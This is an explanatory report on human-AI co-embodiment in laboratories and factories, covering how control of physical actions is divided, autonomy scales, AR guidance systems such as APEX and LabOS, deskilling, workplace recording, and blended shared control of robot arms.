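# Human-AI co-embodiment in laboratories and factories: who controls the physical action and how people oversee it

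## What co-embodiment means and how control of a physical action is divided

Human-AI co-embodiment is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system jointly carry out a physical task through the person's body, robotic hardware, or both. In a research laboratory or factory, a technician may follow instructions that an AI displays in a headset, an operator and a computer may steer the same robot arm, or software may pick the next experiment and send it to the instruments while the chemist responsible for it is asleep. The person's control over the physical action varies greatly between these cases. People call much of this equipment "autonomous", but the word does little to describe how much control the person has.

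### One action, six decisions

Take something dull. A chemist wants to hold a reaction mixture at 80 °C for an hour. Someone or something has to settle six matters:

1. Set the aim: make this compound, in at least this yield.
2. Choose the plan: 80 °C, one hour, stirrer on.
3. Authorise it: agree that this heating may happen.
4. Issue the command: send the target temperature to the heater.
5. Carry it out: warm the vessel.
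6. Stop it: switch off after an hour, or sooner if the vessel overheats.

This division of control into six parts is the article's own and does not come from a standard. It is useful because different parties can control different parts. For example, a chemist may set the aim, an AI may choose the temperature, a supervisor may authorise the run, and a thermostat that none of them has considered may stop it.

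Before anyone authorises a plan, there may be a hazard screening, which assesses whether the proposed experiment is dangerous or prohibited. Authorisation is a recorded human decision that permits a stated action or range of actions. The chemist might approve just this one heating or a whole campaign, which is a series of experiments or measurements with one objective and one set of limits. The command then passes through a driver, software that translates a general instruction such as "set temperature" into signals for a particular device.

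Some safeguards can stop an action even if nobody notices a problem. An enforced limit is a bound on physical behaviour applied by hardware or software outside the AI model, such as a cut-out that removes the heater's power at 120 °C whatever the AI has requested. An interlock is a device or circuit that prevents an action until a safe condition holds, such as a door being closed. Engineers call a machine function a safety function if its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, and they design it to a stated reliability. A takeover is the moment when a person resumes direct control from an automated system.

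### Where the term comes from

Lin, Zhang and colleagues proposed the term in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (November 2025) for a combination of human researchers, AI agents and wearable hardware. The person does the physical work, while the AI handles the reasoning by planning, keeping track of the procedure and suggesting corrections. The wearable device streams what is happening to the AI and shows the AI's feedback to the wearer. The Harvard-led group kept a person in the arrangement because, they argue, current robots cannot manage long, dexterous, safety-critical work such as fabrication in a cleanroom. Their demonstration, the APEX system, put mixed-reality goggles on people who were making microdevices in a cleanroom.

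This report uses "co-embodiment" in a wider sense that includes robotic hardware. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines "agentic embodied AI" as a persistent agent that joins scientific reasoning, perception of the experiment and laboratory action in a single controller, under explicit feasibility and safety constraints, so that the laboratory is the agent's body. Harvard SEAS's *New Initiative Aims to Develop AI for Science and Research* announces APEX+, a programme for AI that guides people through augmented reality and also connects directly to instruments or robots. The direct connection was a goal at the time of the announcement, and the Harvard team had built a prototype pair of glasses for physical tasks.

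A broad definition of co-embodiment includes cases that fit the word poorly. A chemist who approves a run and goes home is not embodying anything in the ordinary sense, and Zhuang and colleagues want as little human intervention as possible, which is nearly the opposite of Lin and colleagues' aim. The argument for the broad definition is that the person and the AI still divide one physical action between them, and that the division can change partway through. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that lets a person take over a laboratory robot arm after a fault, such as a dropped vial. The same arm is used before and after the takeover, so it would be odd for a definition to cover only one of those stages.

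### Agents, laboratories and robots

An agent is an AI system, here usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and issuing a series of actions, which need not be physical. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) has a separate level for systems that can call software, databases or code but cannot move anything, and it warns that "agentic" describes an architecture and does not imply higher quality. The same model may run both an agent that can only recommend a temperature of 80 °C and one that can switch on the heater.

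A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results inform the next choice. This feedback is its distinguishing feature. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes it from a robotic laboratory, which automates predefined operations, and from a "dark" laboratory, which is designed to run for long periods and handle its own faults. The software need not be a language model. Zhuang and colleagues point out that many such platforms use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for picking the most useful next trial, and adjust numbers without understanding why an experiment failed.

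A collaborative robot is an industrial robot intended to work close to people, often without a fence and with limits on its speed or force. It need not use AI, and many collaborative robots repeat a fixed program. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot controlled by such a model could take the instruction "put the flask on the hotplate" and produce the motion itself. This is convenient, but it gives a person less to inspect beforehand than a list of programmed positions would.

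### Three arrangements

When an AI guides a person, it can recommend and warn, but the person acts. For example, a chemist reads "set to 80 °C" in a headset and decides whether to turn the dial.

In shared control, a person and an AI both influence the same machine's motion, either at the same time or by taking turns within one task. Engineers have long called the first sharing control and the second trading control. For example, an operator might share control by using a joystick to guide a robot arm carrying a hot vessel to a stand while software corrects the path. Wu and colleagues built a system for trading control. Once the operator has taken over, the movements of a hand controller directly set the arm's velocity, and no AI adds its own commands.

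In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, watches, and intervenes, while the machine handles the individual actions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a working example in chemistry. An agent chose which samples to measure on an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies their components by mass, and it used the results to find the best-performing oxidant. The agent could not access the instrument directly or change the campaign's limits, and nothing ran until a researcher had approved and enabled the campaign.

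| Decision | AI guides a person | Person and AI steer one machine | AI commands equipment under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Person | Person | Person |
| Choose the plan | AI proposes, person accepts or changes | Person, with AI adjusting the details | AI, within limits that a person set |
| Authorise it | Person, often just by going ahead | Person, by starting the task or switching the AI's help on | Person, for one action or a whole campaign |
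| Issue the command | Person | Person and AI, together or in turn | AI, usually through other software |
| Carry it out | Person's hands | The shared machine | Instruments and robots |
| Stop it | Person, or an enforced limit | Person, AI or an enforced limit | Person, AI or an enforced limit |

These are typical cases, and real systems depart from them. The authorisation row is the least clear-cut. A chemist who follows a headset's advice consents to the heating by turning the dial, but this is not authorisation in the strict sense unless somebody recorded the decision. In supervisory control the person is further from the action, so authorisation depends more on the recorded approval.

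### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the action cannot go ahead without them, so a heater stays off until the chemist presses "approve". A person is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself and the person watches and can step in, so the heater turns on unless the chemist cancels. The two arrangements differ most when the person stops paying attention, because the system then waits in the first case and proceeds unchecked in the second.

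Published papers use these terms much more loosely. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes an autonomy scale for large shared facilities such as neutron sources and describes an operator who can veto significant deviations as "in-the-loop". By the definitions above, that operator is on the loop. Wu and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for a person who drives a robot arm after a fault. Lin and colleagues use it for a headset wearer who asks the AI about earlier steps and receives corrections. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone what the person can prevent.

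The speed of a process often determines which role a person can have in controlling it. Le Houx's rule for feedback control is that the total delay, from reading the detector to moving the equipment, should be at most a tenth of the time in which the process changes noticeably. In his example, a scientist wants to observe a crack in steps of 100 nanometres as it grows at 1 micrometre per second. The crack covers one step in 100 milliseconds, so the whole loop should take at most 10 milliseconds. A person cannot approve each action that quickly, and can only authorise a range of actions beforehand and watch the process. When a flask takes minutes to warm, a person has time to approve every temperature change, and a laboratory that gives up this approval does so for convenience or cost.

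The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of monitoring work in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do.

### Why one level of autonomy is not enough

The common way to describe how control is divided is with a single number. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could divide the work of operating remote underwater vehicles, and their ten levels of automation became the model for many later scales. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time. Because approval and veto are separate levels and a system is assigned only one, the scale cannot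 fully describe a system in which a chemist must approve the heating and can also stop it midway.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the earlier scale of automation more flexible. It split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it, and let a designer automate each to a different extent. For example, a computer could read and interpret a thermometer by itself while a person chose the temperature. This is an improvement, but approval and veto are still levels on the scale for choosing an action, rather than separate parts of the model.

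In a 2020 text hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that one-dimensional levels of automation can only represent situations in which more automation means less human control. He also cited Sheridan's own surprise, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

Laboratory scientists also rank automation by level, largely following the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles, but their scales disagree. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) counts any system at level three or above as a self-driving laboratory. Le Houx reserves the term for level five, the top of his scale. Wu and colleagues place the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that synthesises inorganic powders, at level four of five, with "minimal human intervention". Le Houx considers it fully autonomous and says it runs without human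 supervision. Some of this disagreement comes only from using different scales. But minimal intervention is not the same as no supervision, which matters in a laboratory with furnaces, and neither rating specifies who can switch the furnaces off.

Le Houx's unusually explicit scale illustrates the difficulty. His table has columns for who moves the equipment and who interprets the data, but none for who authorises or stops an action, although his description of level four mentions the operator's veto. Nor does the power to stop decline steadily as the levels rise. At level one, a scripted scan continues even if the sample has degraded, but at level three the system returns control to a person as soon as the data fall outside the model's confidence bounds or the computation becomes too slow. On paper, the more autonomous system therefore has the better provision for stopping, which is the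 kind of case that Shneiderman says a ladder cannot represent. The scale is a blueprint, and Le Houx reports no trial of it.

Rating automation on more than one dimension helps somewhat. R&D World reports on a framework from the journal *SLAS Technology* that rates a laboratory's methods, analysis and hypotheses separately, so one laboratory can be fully automated in data analysis but barely assisted in forming hypotheses. The framework also requires human checkpoints between stages. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a single six-level scale based on the degree of human intervention. It asks for capability, reliability and risk, among other things, to be reported separately, but does not include authority.

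A system's level on the autonomy scale doesn't show who controls the physical action, so that should be stated separately. Suppose that in two laboratories an agent chooses each heating temperature, within a fixed range, from the result of the last run. In the first, the agent has direct access to the heater and nobody reviews its choices. In the second, it can only submit requests, which separate software checks, and a researcher must approve the campaign before heating starts. Both fit level three of that scale, "closed-loop autonomy". *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* comes closer to capturing the difference by asking for evidence of "action authority", along with feedback, recovery and constraints. For the heated vessel, that means stating whose approval the heater needs and which person or device can cut its power.

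## When the AI guides and a person's hands do the work

A person working under an AI's guidance can refuse a wrong instruction before it has any effect. The protection this gives depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether the person can tell.

### How APEX turns a scene into advice

APEX, the system that Lin and colleagues tested in a cleanroom, guides people through microfabrication, a long sequence of coating, exposing and etching silicon wafers. The wearer looks through goggles that show live video of the room with instructions drawn over it. The goggles also record hand positions and gaze direction and map the room in three dimensions, which helps the software work out which machine the wearer is using.

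Four agents, all built on Google's Gemini models, turn these recordings into advice. Before anyone enters the cleanroom, the user describes the device they want and the Planning agent writes a protocol. The agent divides the protocol into standard operating procedures, which are step-by-step instructions for single processes such as coating a wafer. It starts from a library of expert-curated procedures, but it can also search the literature and write a new one.

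Once the work begins, the Context agent describes the equipment, materials and surroundings visible in each video frame, and what the person is doing. Its instructions forbid it to infer intentions. A single image may not show whether a wafer is going into a machine or coming out, so the other agents determine that from the step the person has reached.

The Step-tracking agent identifies that step. It divides the last known step into three necessary sub-actions, looks for evidence of each, and advances only when it judges the step complete. It then lists the three most likely current steps, each with a self-assigned confidence score. The Analysis agent compares what the person did with what the step requires, writes a time-stamped log, and sends the goggles an alert, the next action or the answer to a question. The Step-tracking agent also uses this log as its long-term memory, so one misread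 step could cause errors in later predictions.

Lin and colleagues give an example from reactive-ion etching, in which a plasma inside a vacuum chamber removes material from a wafer. The power and duration affect how much material comes off. One batch needed 50 W for 30 seconds, but the user entered 100 W for 10 seconds. APEX displayed an alert that the settings were incorrect and listed the required values so that the user could correct them.

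APEX could not have blocked the start. It has no link to the instruments and detects their status only when the wearer looks at them, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. The goggles show video with a delay of 32 milliseconds, but the advice takes longer because the language models run in the cloud. If someone pressed start immediately, a ten-second etch might finish before a slow alert arrived.

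### What the tests of APEX measured

APEX identified the current step with 51% higher accuracy, on average, than general multimodal models (language models that also accept images). The test images came from etching, spin-coating (spinning a wafer to spread a liquid into a thin film) and photolithography (printing a pattern with light), and the team ran three independent trials. The team charts the comparison with general models for one etching run, in which each result is based on at least 18 video frames. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano often chose the wrong step and missed the final pumping-down of the chamber.

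The comparison favoured APEX, which could draw on its memory of what had already happened, while the general models received the list of steps and a single frame. The full system also beat a version without the Step-tracking and Analysis agents by 41%, so most of its advantage probably comes from its memory of the procedure. That memory is useful, but a comparison with a general model given the same history would have been fairer. In a separate test of recognising equipment and materials, where history should matter less, APEX's average lead was 23%. That test used 90 frames and compared APEX with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two OpenAI models.

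Lin and colleagues tested error detection on four etching mistakes, each of which can ruin an experiment irreversibly: opening the chamber before it reached the target vacuum, entering the wrong settings, starting before the setup was complete, and stopping too early. APEX recognised them with an average accuracy of 96%. The team ran five independent trials with at least 25 frames per scenario, which appear to be repeated runs of the software on recorded scenes rather than new people making new mistakes. Choosing these errors because of the damage they cause was sensible, but it means the designers knew in advance what the system had to catch.

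Lin and colleagues compared experts, novices guided by APEX and novices who had only the operating manual. In etching, the guided novices finished about as quickly as the experts, while those with only the manual often failed to finish. In spin-coating, a guided novice met the target for film thickness on the first attempt. Novices with only the manual either failed to make a continuous film or missed the target by a wide margin. In photolithography, the guided novices printed patterns comparable to the experts'.

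It is hard to know how far to trust this result because Lin and colleagues do not state how many novices took part. Their charts use solid and dashed lines for different people, which suggests very small groups. The three thickness measurements behind each average came from different places on the same wafer, so they show that the film was even but not that other novices would succeed. The comparison also favors APEX, because new cleanroom users normally learn from a mentor and a manual for the machine is a poor substitute. A third group with the same steps on a tablet would have shown how much the AI contributed beyond a good checklist.

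APEX also helped the team choose spin-coating settings that would give a soft polymer film a particular thickness. They found the settings after 2 measurements, compared with 12 for an exhaustive sweep of the options. However, an exhaustive sweep is the slowest sensible method, and an experienced engineer or a standard optimisation program might also have needed far fewer than 12.

Five of the paper's 13 authors work at UltraReality Technology, the goggles company, and the senior author declares that he co-founded three companies, including AIScientists. Nobody without a stake in the system has yet published a replication, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

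### Alerts when errors are rare

Even at 96% accuracy, how much a person should trust the system's alerts depends on how often people make mistakes.

If a worker makes an error in 2% of steps, and the system is right 96% of the time on both good and bad steps, then it catches about 19 of the 20 errors in 1,000 steps. It also wrongly flags 4% of the 980 good steps, or about 39, so roughly two alerts in three are false. This is an illustration, not an estimate for APEX, because the 2% is invented and Lin and colleagues' 96% is a single accuracy figure that does not separate missed errors from false alerts.

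The same calculation gives a very different picture for somebody who makes more mistakes:

| Steps with an error (hypothetical) | True alerts per 1,000 steps | False alerts per 1,000 steps | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 39 | 33% |
| 10% | 96 | 36 | 73% |
| 20% | 192 | 32 | 86% |

A system that helps a beginner can become a nuisance to the same person a year later, even if the software hasn't changed. If the person gets 2% of steps wrong, the system could wrongly flag only about 2% of the correct steps for half of its alerts to be right.

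A worker who obeys a false alert may spoil a step that was going well, and one who has dismissed dozens of false alerts may also dismiss a real one. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, lists among the requirements for a usable industrial assistant that it can distinguish acceptable variation from a true deviation and can find the correct local version of a procedure. An assistant that lacks either ability is likely to raise false alerts. For example, if a laboratory changed its etching recipe last month and the assistant still has the old one, it will flag correct entries as errors.

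### LabOS at the biology bench

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a second guidance system, developed by a group led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. The user wears glasses weighing less than 85 grams that stream what the wearer sees and hears to a server. The server passes the video to an AI model in segments of about 5 to 10 seconds, and the advice returns as text or speech. The glasses can display the protocol step by step, suggest the next action, and warn about a breach of sterile technique or a wrong incubation time.

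The length of those segments limits what the system can prevent. An incubation lasts minutes, so a warning after ten seconds is early enough. Adding liquid to the wrong tube takes a second or two, so the warning would usually come too late. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* says the system warns wearers before they make a mistake, which is plausible for slow errors but hard to reconcile with this design for quick ones.

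Before building their own model, Cong and colleagues tested whether existing ones could follow laboratory work. Seven researchers recorded more than 200 videos of experiments, and experts marked the steps and errors in them. On a scale from 0 to 5, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for reconstructing the protocol, and the leading models scored about 2 for identifying errors. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

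The team then trained a specialised model on these recordings and two other collections of laboratory videos. Its largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy in videos held back from training, and it beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure the team used. The specialised model had an advantage because it had trained on material from the same collections as the test videos. The base-rate problem applies here too, so accuracy on test videos is a poor guide to how often the model would raise false alerts during a normal working day.

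The evidence that LabOS helps people is thinner. In one experiment, the system recorded experts altering cancer cells to produce more of a particular protein, then guided junior scientists through the same work. Cong and colleagues report that the junior scientists achieved over 80% efficiency, but they do not say how many took part, and they had no unguided group for comparison. Cong told Scientific American that after one week of training with LabOS the results were identical to experts' and that he "couldn't tell the difference as a professor". He leads the project, so an assessor who did not know whose cells were whose would have been more convincing. In the same article, Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist outside the project, called the direction promising but stressed the need for shared validation standards.

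LabOS is still closely tied to its developers. Cong and colleagues revised their LabOS paper in December 2025, and six of them work at the chip company NVIDIA. Stanford University lists the technology for licensing as a "Lab Prototype". NVIDIA reports that the company Rana is introducing the system, starting in the two laboratories that developed it. The project also overlaps slightly with APEX, as Cong and colleagues thank Ze Yuan, an APEX author, for help with one of their headsets.

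### Refusing advice without the knowledge to judge it

The person in these systems can in principle refuse any instruction. An experienced engineer who reads "set to 100 W" can recognise the number as wrong and ignore it, but a novice would have no reason to. In Lin and colleagues' tests, novices without guidance often could not complete the etching procedure, so they probably could not have spotted a plausible mistake in the guidance. For a novice, the AI effectively chooses the plan, and the person contributes mostly dexterity.

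Alerts do not solve this, because APEX checks whether the person is following the procedure, not whether the procedure is right. If the procedure gave 100 W where 50 W was correct, the system would warn anyone who entered 50 W. This matters more when the Planning agent, rather than an expert, wrote the procedure, because the AI then supplies both the plan and the standard for judging the work, and a novice has nothing independent to compare them with. For APEX's most ambitious plan, a new way of making soft probes for recording brain activity, Lin and colleagues had it work with experienced researchers, who could judge its suggestions for themselves and reject them.

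The human veto still has some value. A novice may not know the correct power but can notice smoke, a cracked wafer or an instruction to open a door that is plainly locked, and can stop and fetch someone. If the AI sent commands directly to the etcher, even this check would be missing. But the veto works best against obviously bad advice, and a beginner would see nothing odd about a setting that is wrong by a factor of two.

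People's sense of control also differs from the control they have. *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020) tested computed assistance in a simulated house-cleaning task. The assistance made people faster, but their reported sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself, may have fallen as assistance increased. Participants seemed willing to accept less agency in exchange for better performance. A cleanroom worker might accept the same trade, and would then be least inclined to question the guidance when it was working well.

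Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, a conceptual framework for AI in headsets, warns that helpful assistance can drift into over-reliance, covert persuasion and blurred responsibility, and proposes that users keep the right to endorse, contest and override it. Novices need help to use this right well, and a better display is one source of help. *RegulAR* (2026) describes a headset system that keeps a graph of the whole task and shows the wearer their progress, the completed actions and the recommended next ones. A wearer who sees that the system has not recorded a finished step as complete has a reason to doubt its next instruction. A display of only the current step would not give them that reason.

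Making people think about what they are doing can also help. In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) gave 16 people headset instructions for making coffee and assembling a circuit, with and without short questions that challenged an assumption, linked an action to its outcome or posed a hypothetical case. In the cleanroom, such a question might be "What would happen to the wafer at twice the power?" People who received the questions scored significantly higher in quizzes about the task and sought more information about it. The experiment did not include bad advice, so it doesn't show whether better understanding would lead anyone to refuse an instruction. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which step-by-step headset guidance made people worse at detecting previous mistakes and encouraged over-reliance.

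The simplest remedy is for the assistant to hand control to an expert when its uncertainty is high, as *From Seeing to Acting* recommends. The assistant must therefore be able to detect when it is uncertain, and the confidence scores in APEX are weak evidence that it can. Lin and colleagues show that the scores stay high throughout several procedures, but a model can also give a high score when it is wrong. A useful score would have to drop when the model loses track of the current step.

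### Learning with guidance, and losing skill

Lin and colleagues claim that APEX cuts the time needed to learn microfabrication from months or years to hours. But they measured how well novices performed while wearing the goggles, and the paper reports no test in which the novices repeated the task without them. Only such a test would show whether they had learned anything. The result for the junior scientists using LabOS has the same gap.

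In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) put a headset inside a welding helmet to show 24 novices the torch's speed, two of its angles, and its distance from the work as they welded real metal. Each novice trained with both this guidance and video instruction, then took tests without live feedback. They did better with headset training than with video, both during practice and in the unassisted tests, mainly because of improvements in torch speed and one of the angles. Guidance therefore doesn't have to leave people dependent on it.

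That finding may not apply to APEX. The welding headset gave learners feedback on their own movements, mostly when a value left its target range, so they still had to make every correction themselves. APEX also recommends the next action, and a person can keep following such recommendations without remembering the sequence. Xu and colleagues also compared their system with videos, and a good instructor might have done better than either.

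Experts face a different risk, deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a work on medical training, defines as the decay of an existing skill through sustained disuse while an AI does the task. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but the skill fades as the decisions accumulate. A beginner who never learned to run the etcher has no such skill to lose, but guidance might keep them from acquiring it.

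The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations) before and after AI assistance became routine at their centres. In procedures without AI, the share in which they found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that it did not report how long they spent looking for growths. The number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, as one would expect if the doctors had lost skill. The study is a reason to investigate further, but it cannot establish that AI caused the decline.

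Aviation offers a closer parallel to guided manual work. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Headset guidance could have a similar effect, since the wearer's hands get constant practice while the software keeps track of the procedure. An engineer could still load a wafer well but take longer to see why the vacuum had failed. Nobody has yet measured this in users of APEX or LabOS, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite.

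A laboratory can guard against deskilling fairly easily. *AI as Teammate* notes that deskilling is, in principle, the easiest to treat of the harms it considers, because people can resume the practice they gave up. Regular runs without the headset would keep experts in practice and show whether novices had learned the work.

### Recording people at work

These systems have to monitor people closely to give advice, and they store much of what they record. The APEX goggles save hand and eye movements along with video, and the software tracks the wearer's position in the room. LabOS also streams sound, so it can capture conversations. Any camera worn on the face will also film colleagues who never put on a headset.

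Written procedures leave out much of what experts do, such as how fast they pour or how they can tell that a step has finished. APEX matches recordings of experts to each step of a procedure and uses them to guide beginners, so some of that knowledge can remain after the expert leaves. The automatic log also helps when something goes wrong, because it records details that few people would write down while wearing gloves. In one demonstration, a user asked APEX about the etching timer and learned that they had set it to 30 seconds during step 4, and when they had started entering it.

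Such a log has limits as evidence. APEX reads the instruments through a camera, so each entry records the model's reading of the display. In one photolithography run it logged an exposure time of "~6.2 s", and the instrument's own record, if one exists, would be a better source for that number. An investigator who relied on the log alone could also miss mistakes the system failed to notice, because the same models write the log and look for errors.

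The recordings that help a laboratory trace a failed batch to step 4 also show who was doing that step, how long they hesitated and where they were looking. An employer could use the same recordings to improve a confusing instruction or to rank staff. Cong and colleagues plan to train LabOS on recordings of experts, so experienced workers would help build a system that makes their experience less scarce. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sending data to cloud-hosted models reduces security, and they propose running the models on the goggles instead. That would protect the recordings from outsiders but not from misuse by the employer. Neither team says who may view the recordings, how long a laboratory may keep them, or whether a worker can decline to wear the device.

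## When a person and an AI steer the same machine

Someone who reads an instruction in a headset can refuse it, because nothing moves until they act. Refusing is harder when a person and an AI both send commands to one robot arm, since the AI's command may already be part of the motion by the time the person notices it. Operators use teleoperation, or steering from a distance, to handle radioactive material or work in deep water with robot arms. Direct teleoperation is slow and tiring because a joystick controls only a few of the arm's movements at once and a camera image gives a poor sense of depth. An AI can supply some of the missing precision if it correctly infers what the operator is trying to do.

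### Blending two commands

The usual way to share control is to take a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − a) · u_person + a · u_AI

Here u is the command that the robot receives, and a is the AI's share of control, from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full AI control). In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) wrote assistance in this form and showed that it covers many earlier methods, such as artificial force fields that push a robot away from obstacles. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they argued that the split should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. Some papers use the same symbol for the person's share, so a value of 0.8 can mean mostly AI control in one paper and mostly human control in another.

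To compute its own command, the AI has to guess the person's goal. The simplest guess is the nearest object, but the path so far is often a better clue. Suppose the gripper has travelled 30 cm and is now 10 cm from a beaker and 12 cm from a flask. The beaker was 25 cm from the starting point and the flask was 40 cm from it. A person reaching for the beaker would have gone 15 cm out of their way, but a person reaching for the flask only 2 cm, so the flask is the more likely goal. When Dragan and Srinivasa applied both methods to recordings of real users, the path-based method identified the right object for much more of each movement.

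The AI also needs a measure of its confidence. One option is c = 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 cm and the flask is 10 cm away, the confidence is 0.75. The designer decides how strongly the AI's share of control should depend on its confidence. A "timid" rule caps the share so that the person always keeps some influence, and an "aggressive" rule gives the AI full control once its confidence passes a threshold.

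The AI's share of control can also be based on the probability of the most likely goal, but this probability can be misleadingly high when the AI doesn't know the person's actual goal. If the AI knows only about the flask and the beaker, and the person is reaching for a tap, the flask may get a probability of 95% merely because the beaker fits the movement even worse. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes measuring how well the person's movement fits the best goal in absolute terms. If no known goal fits, the AI's share falls and the person steers.

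Dragan and Srinivasa tested the timid and aggressive rules with eight students, who moved their own arms to make a robot grasp one of two objects. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 30.1 seconds longer when the AI predicted the wrong object than when it predicted the right one. On difficult tasks, the aggressive rule was faster for every user when the prediction was correct, but it was slower whenever the prediction was wrong. They estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the AI is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That threshold is rough because the study had only eight users, and it would change with the time an operator needs to recover from a mistake.

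Some users followed the robot's motion under the aggressive rule without realising that they were no longer in control. They thought the robot was matching their movements very well. This did no harm because the AI had the right goal, but an operator who can't tell who is steering is less likely to notice when the AI has the wrong goal.

### Two safe commands and one collision

Blending can fail even when the AI has correctly identified where the person wants to go. Suppose a flask stands directly between the gripper and its destination. The person steers 30° to the left and the AI steers 30° to the right, at the same speed. Either route is safe, but an equal blend cancels the sideways motion and leaves only the forward motion, so the gripper moves straight toward the flask at 87% of that speed.

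Moderately changing the AI's share doesn't fix this. If the flask is 30 cm away and the gripper must pass at least 10 cm from its centre, a straight path must point at least 19.5° to one side of the flask. The blend does that only if the AI's share is below about 19% or above about 81%, and every value in between causes a collision. An operator would normally see the danger and steer harder to the left, but would then be working against the assistance just when a collision is close.

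*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes this kind of failure and warns that it can be very hard to predict. The averaging rule assumes that each party has only one plan. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) shows that a more general method reduces to the weighted average when that assumption holds, and proves that averaging is generally not the best way to combine safety, efficiency and agreement between the two parties.

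The most direct remedy is to choose one plan. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes switching control as a special case of blending in which one party's share is 100%. The gripper then goes left or right but never through the middle. But the chosen party's mistakes go straight to the motors. In Trautman's example, a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly believes that the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A system that gives full control to whoever grabs the wheel will swerve.

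A designer can instead keep the blend and shrink the AI's share when the two commands conflict. For robot arms that people control through a brain-computer interface, *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) raises the person's share when the disagreement is large so that they can break away. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share from the angle between the commands, the AI's uncertainty and how hard the person pushes. By this formula, if the operator in the flask example pushes the control to 30% of its range, the AI's share soon drops below 5%, low enough to clear the flask. If both steer the same way and the AI is fully confident, the same push leaves the AI's share at about 78%.

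In a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues measured how long it took from the start of a person's correction until the robot's motion was within 20% of what the person had commanded. The median was 0.20 seconds with their adaptive blend, close to the 0.15 seconds of a full handover. A fixed equal blend took 1.15 seconds, long enough for a gripper moving at 20 cm per second to travel 23 cm, most of the distance to the flask.

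Trautman proposes planning for the person and the AI jointly. The software compares combinations of routes the person may intend, routes the AI could take and ways obstacles may move, then picks the combination with the highest joint probability. In the flask example, the AI may rate the right-hand route only slightly higher than the left-hand one. Since the person clearly wants to go left, the best joint plan is to go left. The weighted average uses only the AI's first choice, so it leaves out the AI's left-hand option.

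A simpler fix is a guard that ignores any unsafe command from the person, but Trautman objects that the person may have information the AI lacks. In his example, the operator of a robot in a crowded corridor hears that a lift is coming and steers towards the crowd, expecting it to clear. A guard would reject the command and leave the robot stuck by the wall. Joint planning keeps the route through the crowd as an unlikely possibility, and the robot takes it once the operator asks for it.

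The mathematical case for joint planning is strong, but it rests on proofs and thought experiments rather than a trial with operators. The proofs also assume that the joint probabilities are known. In practice, a designer has to approximate how people and obstacles behave, and a poor model could rule out the route that the person rightly wants.

Newer systems use a vision-language-action model to assist the person. In *Assistron* (2026), users rearranged objects to match a picture, giving spoken instructions and stepping in with a joystick when necessary. They spent half as much time actively steering as they did with the joystick alone. Spoken instructions also make the user's goal clearer, although "move the flask" doesn't specify which side of the beaker to pass.

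### Feeling the AI through the handle

In the systems above, software merges the two commands and the operator sees only the result. Haptic shared control instead merges them as forces on a single handle. The person pushes the handle while a motor inside it pushes towards the path the AI recommends, and the handle's resulting position is the command to the robot. The person can feel the AI's recommendation before the robot has moved far, and can overpower the motor if it is weak enough.

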